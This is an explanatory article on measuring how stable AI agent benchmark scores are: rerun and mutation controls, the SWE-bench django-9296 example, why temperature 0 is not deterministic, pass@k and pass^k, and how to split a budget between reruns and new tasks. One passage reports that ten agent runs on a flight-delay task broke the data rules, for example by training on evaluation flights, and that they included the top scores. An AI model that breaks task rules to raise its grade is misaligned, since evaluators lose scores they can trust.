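# Mutation and rerun controls for checking the stability of AI agent evaluation results

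## Success rates, reruns and mutated tasks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps. It can open files, run commands, look at the output and decide what to do next. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks where each attempt is scored automatically, and they usually summarize the results as a success rate. An agent that solves 300 out of 500 tasks has a success rate of 60%. People use these rates to choose which model to deploy or to decide whether a change to an agent improved it.

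An agent's success rate on a benchmark can change even when the agent stays the same. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a second run may give a different score. Evaluators measure this effect of chance with a *rerun control*, in which they repeat the same tasks unchanged. Rewriting the tasks in ways that shouldn't matter, such as renaming variables in the code the agent has to repair, may also change the score. Evaluators measure this effect with a *mutation control*, in which they run altered versions that should be equally solvable.

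### One task, from prompt to grade

The parts of an agent evaluation are easiest to see in code repair. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's complete code, averaging about 438,000 lines, from before anyone addressed the issue. The agent has to write a patch, a set of edits to that code. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 of these tasks, and much of the research on agent reliability uses it.

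One of the 500 tasks, django-9296, involves Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its `Paginator` class, which splits a long list into pages. The task matches an old ticket on the project's tracker, *Paginator just implement the __iter__ function*. In it, a user points out that going through all the pages means using a helper called `page_range`, and that an ordinary Python loop over the paginator would be more natural. The user also suggests the code, a three-line method.

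Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave this task to Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized language model. A language model only produces text, so it needs a *scaffold*, the software that supplies its tools, prompts and step loop and turns its text into action. The three researchers wrote their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent. The model reads the issue, reasons that it must first find where `Paginator` is defined, and writes a search command. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again with the whole conversation. This repeats until the model has made its edits.

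The patch then goes to the *grader*, which in SWE-bench is a program that applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of the tests must have failed before the fix and must pass after it, which shows that the patch dealt with the issue. The others (a median of 51 per task) already passed and must still pass, which shows that the patch broke nothing. For example, Django 4.2's test for page iteration splits the list 1, 2, 3 into pages of two items, loops over the pages, and expects the first to hold 1 and 2 and the second to hold 3. The grader gives only a pass or a fail, so a patch that fails because of one misplaced line scores the same as an empty one.

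The success rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks as solved. It depends on both the model and the scaffold, which is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "an agent" as the two working together. It also depends on the settings and the exact version of the benchmark, so a success rate belongs to a *configuration*, meaning one fixed combination of model, scaffold, settings and benchmark. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two published SWE-bench Verified scores that were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The two reports had used different scaffolds, and even after reading both, the researchers could not tell which score to cite.

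### One attempt is one draw

Bjarnason and colleagues held the configuration fixed on django-9296 and also set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next token (a word or part of one). At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, so two runs should be identical.

The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent guessed which file held the class, searched only there, inserted the new method where it broke Python's syntax, and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code, found the right place and passed. The model, scaffold and task were the same in both runs. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, or the way a server batches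 requests, can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

The agent has some probability of solving django-9296, rather than always solving it or always failing, and the two runs were two draws from that probability. The probability varies by task, such as 90% on one and 50% on another in Anthropic's illustration. A single pass rules out a probability of zero but little else, since an agent that solves the task one time in five will sometimes pass a single run.

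Averaging over many tasks helps, though it does not remove the problem. Take a toy benchmark of four tasks on which an agent's true probabilities of success are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Its true success rate is their average, 60%. Now run each task once. The agent always solves the task with probability 1 and never the one with probability 0, so everything hangs on the other two:

| Tasks solved | Reported success rate | Chance of this report |
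|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

A single run cannot establish an agent's true success rate. On a benchmark of several hundred tasks, lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out, but the remaining error can still be as large as the improvements researchers announce.

Most papers nonetheless report a success rate from one run per task, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that most of the language-model studies it reviews similarly neglect repeated trials. A reliable percentage is hard to determine because papers often omit the details. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of twelve benchmark papers, scored by a single auditor, only two earned full marks for stating how they sampled the model and how many passes each task received.

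### The same test again, or an equivalent test

The rerun control checks whether the same test would give the same score again. An evaluator repeats the attempts with the same configuration and tasks, starting each one in a fresh environment so that nothing carries over. For django-9296, the evaluator counts how many attempts out of, say, twenty pass.

If nineteen do, the result is stable, but only for one wording of one issue in one state of Django's code. The model may be good at finding its way around an unfamiliar program, or it may have seen this class, under the same names, many times in training, since both the code and the fix are public. Rerunning cannot distinguish these explanations because every rerun uses the same names. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about computer-security challenges in which an agent must exploit a planted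 weakness in a program to recover a secret string. Many of these challenges are also public, so an agent's success may depend on recognisable names or a familiar layout rather than on reasoning about the code.

The mutation control changes only features of a task that should not affect the result. For the Django task, an evaluator could rename local variables throughout the code, swap the two branches of an `if` statement while negating its condition, or add a block that never runs. The program would behave as before, the issue text would be the same, and the three-line method from the ticket would still be a correct answer. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) altered SWE-bench tasks in this way and left the test files unchanged to keep the same standard for success. The original is the *seed task*, each altered version is a *mutant*, and an alteration that leaves both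 the correct solution and the grading unchanged is a *meaning-preserving mutation*. This control checks whether an equivalent test would give the same score. If the success rate drops on the mutants by more than chance can explain, some of the original score depended on task features that have no bearing on what counts as a correct solution.

It is hard to show that a difference between a mutant and its seed task is larger than chance can explain, because the result of a run on a mutant also varies by chance. If the failed Django run had been on a mutant and the successful one on the seed task, almost anyone would have blamed the mutation. Both runs in fact used the unaltered task, so a mutation could not have caused the difference. Mahmud and colleagues say of their own experiment that a failure on a mutant and a pass on the original are not enough to show that the mutation caused the failure.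 A mutation control therefore cannot be interpreted without reruns of the seed tasks, although a rerun control is useful without any mutants.

### Which tasks the score is about

Any success rate is also ambiguous in a way that neither control resolves. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark represents. The same average can estimate either, but the uncertainty around it differs a great deal between the two.

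For budget reasons, Mahmud and colleagues used 28 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Rerunning each task ten thousand times would have given them an almost exact success rate for those 28. They would still have had only 28 tasks from which to judge all the other repairs a programmer might ask for, and a different 28 might have been easier or harder. The success rate on the fixed set is uncertain only because results vary between runs, but the success rate on the wider population of tasks also depends on which tasks were selected, and reruns don't reduce that uncertainty. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* points out in announcing the publication.

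The right target depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A team checking whether last week's change made its agent worse on its own test suite can treat the suite as fixed. A company wondering how the agent will handle its private code is asking about a population of tasks. Mahmud and colleagues state that they treat their tasks as fixed, so their error bars cover variation between runs on those tasks but not variation from the choice of tasks.

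Adding mutants of a task does little to show how an agent would perform on other tasks. Twenty mutants of django-9296 are all versions of a request to make a paginator iterable, and an agent that is strong on Django will be strong on most of them. The mutants sample a narrower population, which is all the versions of the seed task that a given mutation procedure could have produced. Mahmud and colleagues drew their mutants at random so that the average result on the ones they ran would estimate the average over all the ones they might have run.

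### Other uses of "mutation" and "family"

In software engineering, *mutation testing* is a long-established technique for grading a program's tests, a purpose nearly opposite to that of a mutation control. A programmer plants a small fault in a working program, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the tests have a gap. A changed outcome is therefore desirable in mutation testing but a warning in a mutation control. Mutation testing also excludes mutants that behave just like the original, because no test could ever kill them, while a mutation control needs mutants of exactly that kind.

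Both senses now appear in writing about agents. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) stays close to the older technique. It describes running faulty variants of a program against a test and giving credit only when one of the test's assertions fails, not for a crash. Other researchers plant the faults in the agent itself. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a mutation score for agent test suites, with separate scores for changes to the prompt, tools, model and context. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) uses small, realistic faults in an agent's configuration and counts a fault as detected when the pass rate falls by at least ten percentage points. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) runs each altered workflow three times per test and uses the majority result to decide whether the test detected the change. All four papers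 use mutation to evaluate tests, whereas a mutation control keeps the tests and the agent the same and changes only the task.

"Family" causes a milder confusion because it can mean two things. Honarvar and colleagues use it for one security challenge and all the versions they generate from it, 24 in total including the original. They contrast this with the usual "pointwise" benchmark, in which every challenge stands alone. But "task family" could also mean a kind of work, such as code repair or customer service, so "differences between families" could refer to either individual challenges with their variants or kinds of work. Calling a seed task and its mutants a *variant set* leaves *task family* free to mean a kind of work.

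## Running the same task many times

In a rerun control, runs should differ only by chance. The evaluator therefore fixes and records the configuration before the first run: the exact model version, the scaffold version, the temperature, the benchmark version, the grader, and the limits on steps, time and output length.

Limits on a run, such as the number of tokens allowed per answer, are easy to overlook and can determine the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the small language model Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems several times and changed only the number of tokens it could write per answer. The model scored 0.08% with 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. Runs with different limits have different configurations, so the gap between their scores does not measure chance variation.

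Agents also depend on things outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists retrieved documents, stored memory, web pages, databases and the clock, among others. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, can make a model's sampling repeatable, but web pages can still change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal suggest using snapshots or recorded tool outputs to keep such inputs the same.

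In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) pinned the versions of their scaffolds and the names of their models, but they could not stop the companies hosting the models from changing the software behind those names. The variation they measured includes any such changes.

Each run starts in a fresh environment. If a second run on django-9296 began with the files that the first run had edited, the new method might already be there, and the tests would pass without any work from the agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave every run its own container, a sealed-off system with its own files. Any simulated user must be restarted too. Each rerun in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, began with a new environment, simulated user and agent.

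The evaluator records the outcomes in a grid, with a row for each task and a column for each run. Each column gives one run's success rate, and the rows show which tasks the agent solves reliably. If the evaluator saves only each run's total, the information about individual tasks cannot be recovered.

Runs that crash or time out stay in the grid as failures. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the touchscreen systems in cars. Excluding such runs would have made the agent look far more consistent than it was. The evaluation ran six scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three scenarios gave the same result every time. In the other three, the variation came mainly from runs that ended in an error or hit the step limit before reaching a verdict.

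Equipment faults are harder to classify. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ranked 17 combinations of model and scaffold on Java programming work, and Kimi K2.6 came last. They read the reviews of its runs and traced most of the trouble to the service connecting the scaffold to the model, which had corrupted the arguments of the model's tool calls. The low score was correct for that configuration, including the faulty service, but it was a poor guide to the model itself. Evaluators who keep such runs and record why each one failed can report results both with and without them.

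### From a row of outcomes to pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent solved a task in c out of m runs. Its estimated chance of solving the task in a single attempt is c/m, but that may not be the number a user needs. A programmer who can check each patch and try again cares about *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A company whose agent issues refunds cares more about *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the two like this:

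pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the m runs, that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k).

If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs and k is 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three runs. Only one of these groups contains no successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%. C(7, 3) = 35 groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. If these estimates are right, the agent will almost certainly solve the task at least once in three tries, but will usually also fail at least once.

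Cubing the success rate, which gives 0.7³ = 34.3% here, is simpler but overestimates pass^3 on average, because overestimating the success rate by some amount raises its cube more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The counting formula is unbiased if the runs are independent. It needs at least k runs, and with exactly k it can only return 0 or 1 for each task.

A benchmark's pass@k and pass^k are averages over its tasks, and they can differ between agents with identical success rates. For example, two agents might each attempt the same two tasks ten times. Agent A always solves one task and never solves the other, while Agent B solves each task five times. Both have a success rate of 50%. Agent A's pass@3 and pass^3 are also 50%, because retrying doesn't change its results. Agent B has a pass@3 of 92% and a pass^3 of 8%.

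The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues in which an agent interacts with a simulated user. The older measure, pass@k, comes from work on code generation.

### Ten runs of 500 tasks

The Django example comes from a large rerun control that Bjarnason and colleagues published in February 2026. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B trained further as a coding agent; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model with 123 billion parameters. They ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features and which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model. They ran each combination at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of these 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, each the full record of one attempt.

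The table gives the average success rate over the ten runs, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points, which is roughly how far a typical run falls from the average.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
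| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The gap was widest for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, where one run scored 60.6% and another 66.6%. A researcher who got the lower score before changing a prompt and the higher score afterwards could report a six-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

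That is the most extreme pair out of ten runs, so it overstates the usual difference. Two runs of that configuration picked at random typically differ by about two points. But Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers announce improvements of only two or three points based on single runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* reports similar standard deviations across three reruns, 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, although three runs give only a very rough estimate.

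Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six rows, and the standard deviation rose in four of them. Those increases may be due to chance, since a standard deviation from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter. But DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, and those drops are much too large to be chance. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to get steadier results may therefore measure a much weaker agent than the one people use.

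### Where two runs part

A language model generates each token from all the text before it, so a single different token changes the input to every later one. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs in nano-agent to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, the median was the fifth token, and for Qwen3-32B it was the ninth. Temperature 0 moved these medians to token 56 and token 32. Trajectories run to thousands of tokens, and the runs typically diverged within the first 1%.

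By that standard, the two Qwen3-32B runs on django-9296 produced identical output for a long time. They first differed at token 94, in the phrase that introduced the search for the class. Their first commands then differed, and from then on the model read different search results in each run.

One pair of runs can't establish that the phrase decided the outcome, because either run could still have gone differently after token 94. A proper test would restart the agent many times from just after each phrase and compare the success rates, which Bjarnason and colleagues did not do for django-9296. They expect results to vary more on longer tasks, since more steps follow the split, but they didn't vary task length to check.

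### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the choice isn't random. But the scores can change slightly between runs because computers round as they add.

Suppose a machine that keeps only three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the answer. This also happens in the last digit on graphics processors, which keep more digits but add very long lists of numbers.

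The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the server's fast routines choose the order of addition according to the shape of the data. A request can therefore get slightly different scores when it shares a batch than when it runs alone. This usually makes no difference, but it can swap the two leading tokens when their scores are nearly equal. The choice of routine can matter too. Verma kept the serving software the same and changed only the routine that computes attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The text changed on 39% to 55% of the prompts.

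Hardware also affects results. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the model always choosing the most likely token. Accuracy varied substantially between combinations when the model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format with few digits. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. The researchers recommend 32-bit numbers for anyone who wants reproducible results at temperature 0, but these take twice the memory, and customers of hosted models usually can't choose the number format.

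Besides rounding, tool timeouts and differences in how a simulated user phrases a reply can also make results vary at temperature 0. The amount of variation depends on the task. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each of their configurations 30 times, mostly on short reasoning problems, and compared several temperatures on some of them. Results were about as spread out at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more so. *MemCode* (2026), by contrast, reports six runs at temperature 0 of a system that answers questions about long conversations. The best and worst runs differed by only 0.84 points, or 13 questions out of 1,540.

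An evaluator with full control of the hardware could, in principle, make every run identical. This would help with finding bugs but would not replace a rerun control. On django-9296, the agent would always take the same branch at token 94, so it would appear to solve the task either every time or never. People running the same agent on other machines, or on a busier server, would still get both outcomes.

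### How many tasks change their result

Runs that diverge early often still end with the same grade. The pass@k and pass^k figures show how often this happens. Over five attempts, pass^5 is the share of tasks the agent solves every time, and 1 − pass@5 is the share it never solves. The remaining tasks have mixed results.

For Devstral-2 in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@5 (tasks solved at least once in five attempts) of 76.2% and a pass^5 (tasks solved in all five) of 49.1%. The remaining 27.1% of tasks would be solved in some attempts but not all. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym was less consistent. Its success rate was 34.4%, and it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time.

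Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times through AgentLens, a benchmark with 16 programming scenarios. Each scenario has two versions, one with a neutral simulated user and one with a hostile user, which makes 32 test points. They checked the results with tests and other automatic methods.

| Agent | Solved in all five runs | Solved in none | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 49.1% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
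| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| GLM-5.1 on AgentLens | 15 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 16 of 32 |

Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable points, but that set is half of their benchmark. However, they had picked a model that was likely to give inconsistent results, and an agent that solves nearly everything or nearly nothing can't produce as many mixed results.

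Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found much more agreement between repeated runs in *CONTRACTBENCH*. Their 33 tasks test whether an agent can, for instance, use a download link before it expires and copy it without changing a character. A simulated clock keeps the timing the same in every run, the temperature is 0, and any run that exceeds its budget counts as a failure. They had results from repeated runs, normally three, for 733 combinations of model and task. In 86.6% of these combinations, every run had the same result. Eight tasks accounted for most of the variation, and many of these depend on timing, such as waiting long enough before retrying a request.

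The 86.6% is not directly comparable with the table, because an unstable task is more likely to look stable over three runs than over five. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will get three identical results 73% of the time, but five identical results only 59% of the time. Consistent failure also counts as agreement, and several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested solved almost nothing. Even so, in all these studies some tasks have the same result on every run while others change. The share that changes ranges from about an eighth to a half.

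### A steady total can hide changes

On AgentLens, GLM-5.1's overall quality score varied little over the five runs, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, even though half of the test points had mixed results. One reason is that the score averages the pass rate with five ratings from a language model, so the pass rate makes up only a sixth of the score. The other is that gains on some tasks cancel losses on others.

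The cancelling is easiest to see in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026). REFLEX is an agent that leaves routine choices to a small decision model and calls a large language model only when it has to. Wu and Lim compared it with a baseline agent that used the large model, Qwen3.8-Max, at every step. They ran this baseline twice on the same 100 tasks, with the same prompts and at temperature 0. It solved 88 tasks the first time and 91 the second.

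The baseline solved three more tasks in the second execution, but 15 tasks changed result: it solved nine that it had failed before and failed six that it had solved. If each of the 15 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the total would move by three or more in either direction about 60% of the time. REFLEX scored 95 in both executions, losing four tasks and gaining four. Its settings for retrying failed calls to the decision model differed between the two executions, so chance may not explain all of its changes.

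A developer who compared the two baseline runs task by task, thinking they came from an old and a new version of the agent, would have had six apparent regressions to investigate, none of them caused by a change to the agent.

The rerun also weakened the comparison between REFLEX and the baseline. In the first run, REFLEX led by 95 to 88, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.039). In the second, it led by 95 to 91, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference extended from one point behind to nine points ahead. Wu and Lim acknowledge that this variation limits what anyone can conclude from small differences between single runs.

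### One task, 52 times

This cancelling helps a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, but not somebody who wants an agent for one particular job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied that situation in September 2026 by running agents on a single task. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and must improve its predictions. The grade is continuous rather than pass or fail. It is the chance that the finished program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148.

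Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. They kept the ten runs in the record and reported results with and without them. The figures below exclude them.

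The average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation among runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, so identical runs varied more than the pairings differed. Very little of the variation between identical runs came from the grading. When the researchers retrained some of the finished programs from scratch, the new scores were within about 0.0002 of the originals, so the agents had produced better programs on some runs than on others.

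This makes small comparisons unreliable. The researchers compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one pairing with that of every possible set of three from another pairing that used the same model. The weaker pairing came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time, depending on the pairings, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Switching to a larger model, GLM-5.3, produced a clearer gain, averaging 0.0091 over the same three scaffolds with 52 runs each, but the smaller model still won 28% of single-run comparisons.

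These proportions come from one task and a handful of hosted models, and another task could easily have a wider or narrower spread. Some questions also don't need dozens of runs. All of the runs that kept to the rules beat the starting program, so one run would have been enough to learn that these agents could improve it. When the researchers simulated making three attempts, discarding any that broke the rules and keeping the one that scored best on the evaluation flights, the median score rose by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt, nearly as much as the gain from the larger model.

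## How many reruns are worth paying for

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka were able to run each pairing 52 times because they had only one task. An evaluator with hundreds of tasks must choose between rerunning them and adding new ones. The better choice depends on whether the score is meant to describe only that fixed set of tasks or a wider population of tasks, because reruns cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

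### Chance within a task and differences between tasks

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0 when the agent always passes or always fails and largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. The *run variance*, w, is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks. The *between-task variance*, b, is the variance of p across tasks.

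In the earlier toy benchmark, the agent's probabilities of success on the four tasks were 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The run variance, w, is (0 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.085. The squared distances of the four probabilities from their mean of 0.6 average 0.155, which is b. The sum of b and w always equals the success rate times the failure rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. We can therefore calculate the total from the success rate alone, but not how it splits between b and w. Agents A and B from the previous section both had success rates of 50%. Agent A always gave the same result on each task, so b was 0.25 and w was 0. For Agent B, b was 0 and w was 0.25.

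Suppose an evaluator runs N tasks R times each and averages all the results. Averaging R independent runs of one task divides its variance by R, and averaging over N tasks divides it by N again. If the tasks are fixed, nothing else varies:

variance for the fixed set = w / (N × R)

If the tasks are a random sample from a population, each task's average also varies because p does, which adds b:

variance for the population = (b + w/R) / N

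More runs shrink only the term containing w. The standard error, the typical size of the error in a score, is the square root of the variance. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for 100 tasks with b = 0.15 and w = 0.05.

| Runs per task | Standard error for the population | Standard error for the fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
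| Unlimited | 3.9 | 0 |

Going from one run to five requires 400 extra attempts. This more than halves the error for the fixed set but reduces the error for the population by only half a point. Running 400 new tasks once each instead would have reduced the population error to 2.0 points.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give the same advice for agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. In their example, running 100 tasks four times each produces a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each, though both take 400 attempts.

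### Estimating b and w

One run per task gives only the sum of b and w, but two runs are enough to separate them roughly. Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so w is about half the share of tasks on which they disagree. The baseline agent in Wu and Lim's experiment changed its result on 15 of 100 tasks, so w ≈ 0.075. Its average success rate was 89.5%, which makes the sum about 0.094 and b about 0.02, so most of the variance is chance within tasks.

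With more runs, the evaluator computes q(1 − q) × R/(R − 1) for each task, where q is the share of successes on that task, and averages the results over the tasks to get w. The factor R/(R − 1) is needed because q(1 − q) alone tends to understate the variation between runs when there are only a few. Then b is the variance of the q values minus w/R.

An evaluator could also estimate run variance from the spread of the total scores, but the estimate would be much less precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared the two methods on simulated data with 100 tasks and five runs. Estimates from the total scores had a variance about 500 times larger.

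An evaluator can rerun just a random sample of the tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 outputs. They run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If an agent always gives the same result on each task, the first 880 outputs give the exact score, but the evaluator can't know the results are consistent without some repeats. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the evaluator can report a narrower confidence interval. The evaluator must choose the 220 tasks before seeing any results, because the interval's guarantee depends on the choice being random. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this method gave narrower intervals than sampling runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

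### The most that repetition can achieve

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

intraclass correlation = b / (b + w)

It is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. In the 100-task example it is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

For the population, the variance of a score is (b + w)/N with one run per task and b/N with unlimited runs. Dividing the first by the second gives a ceiling on what repetition can achieve:

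ceiling = 1 + w/b

Unlimited reruns would reduce the variance by a factor of 1 divided by the intraclass correlation. In the example, this factor is 1.33, so the standard error would fall by 13%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this ceiling for 16 models. Each model attempted 99 recent problems from the programming practice site LeetCode, with two different prompts and five runs per prompt, and LeetCode's judge graded the 15,840 programs. Excluding two models with inconsistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited reruns would therefore narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. The gain is small because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

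Each model in this experiment wrote one program in a single turn, without tools, so the experiment did not test agents. Nearly all the models ran at temperature 0.3. Zhou and colleagues say that tool use and multi-turn work need separate treatment, and that a higher temperature could raise the ceiling.

Agents sometimes have much higher ceilings. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on the benchmarks GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, whose questions require information from several documents. For SWE-bench Verified, w is the number of tasks multiplied by the squared standard deviation of the run totals. The values marked "about" are rough because they come from ten or fewer runs.

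| Agent or model | Benchmark | Intraclass correlation | Ceiling | Largest possible cut in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 models (Zhou and colleagues) | LeetCode, single-turn | 0.74 | 1.34 | 14% |
| GPT-5 with search (Mustahsan and colleagues) | GAIA, level 1 | 0.77 | 1.29 | 12% |
| GPT-5 with search (Mustahsan and colleagues) | FRAMES | 0.50 | 2.02 | 30% |
| GPT-4o with search (Mustahsan and colleagues) | GAIA, level 3 | 0.30 | 3.29 | 45% |
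| Devstral-2, nano-agent (Bjarnason and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | about 0.74 | about 1.4 | about 14% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym (Bjarnason and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | about 0.5 | about 2 | about 30% |
| Baseline agent (Wu and Lim) | 100 tasks | about 0.2 | about 5 | about 55% |

A low intraclass correlation does not necessarily mean an agent is unreliable. Wu and Lim's baseline has the lowest value in the table, yet it solved 82 of its 100 tasks both times. Nearly all the tasks were easy for it, so the tasks differed little and b was small.

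Whether a gain in accuracy is real depends on the standard error of the difference. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting a gain only if the intraclass correlation also rises, but the variance formulas don't support this rule. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5%, but GPT-5 had the lower correlation, so anyone following the rule would not trust the gain.

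### When a new task costs more than another run

Each new task costs money to prepare because somebody has to write it, set up its environment and check its tests. If preparation were free, running as many tasks as possible once each would give the most precise estimate for the population. If each task costs T to prepare and each run costs C, then N tasks with R runs each cost N × (T + R × C).

Putting this budget into the population variance leaves two terms that depend on R. One is b × C × R, which grows with more runs, and the other is w × T / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

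best R = √( (w/b) × (T/C) )

In the 100-task example, w/b is 1/3. If preparing a task costs as much as 75 runs, the best number of runs is √25 = 5. If it costs as much as three runs, the best number is one.

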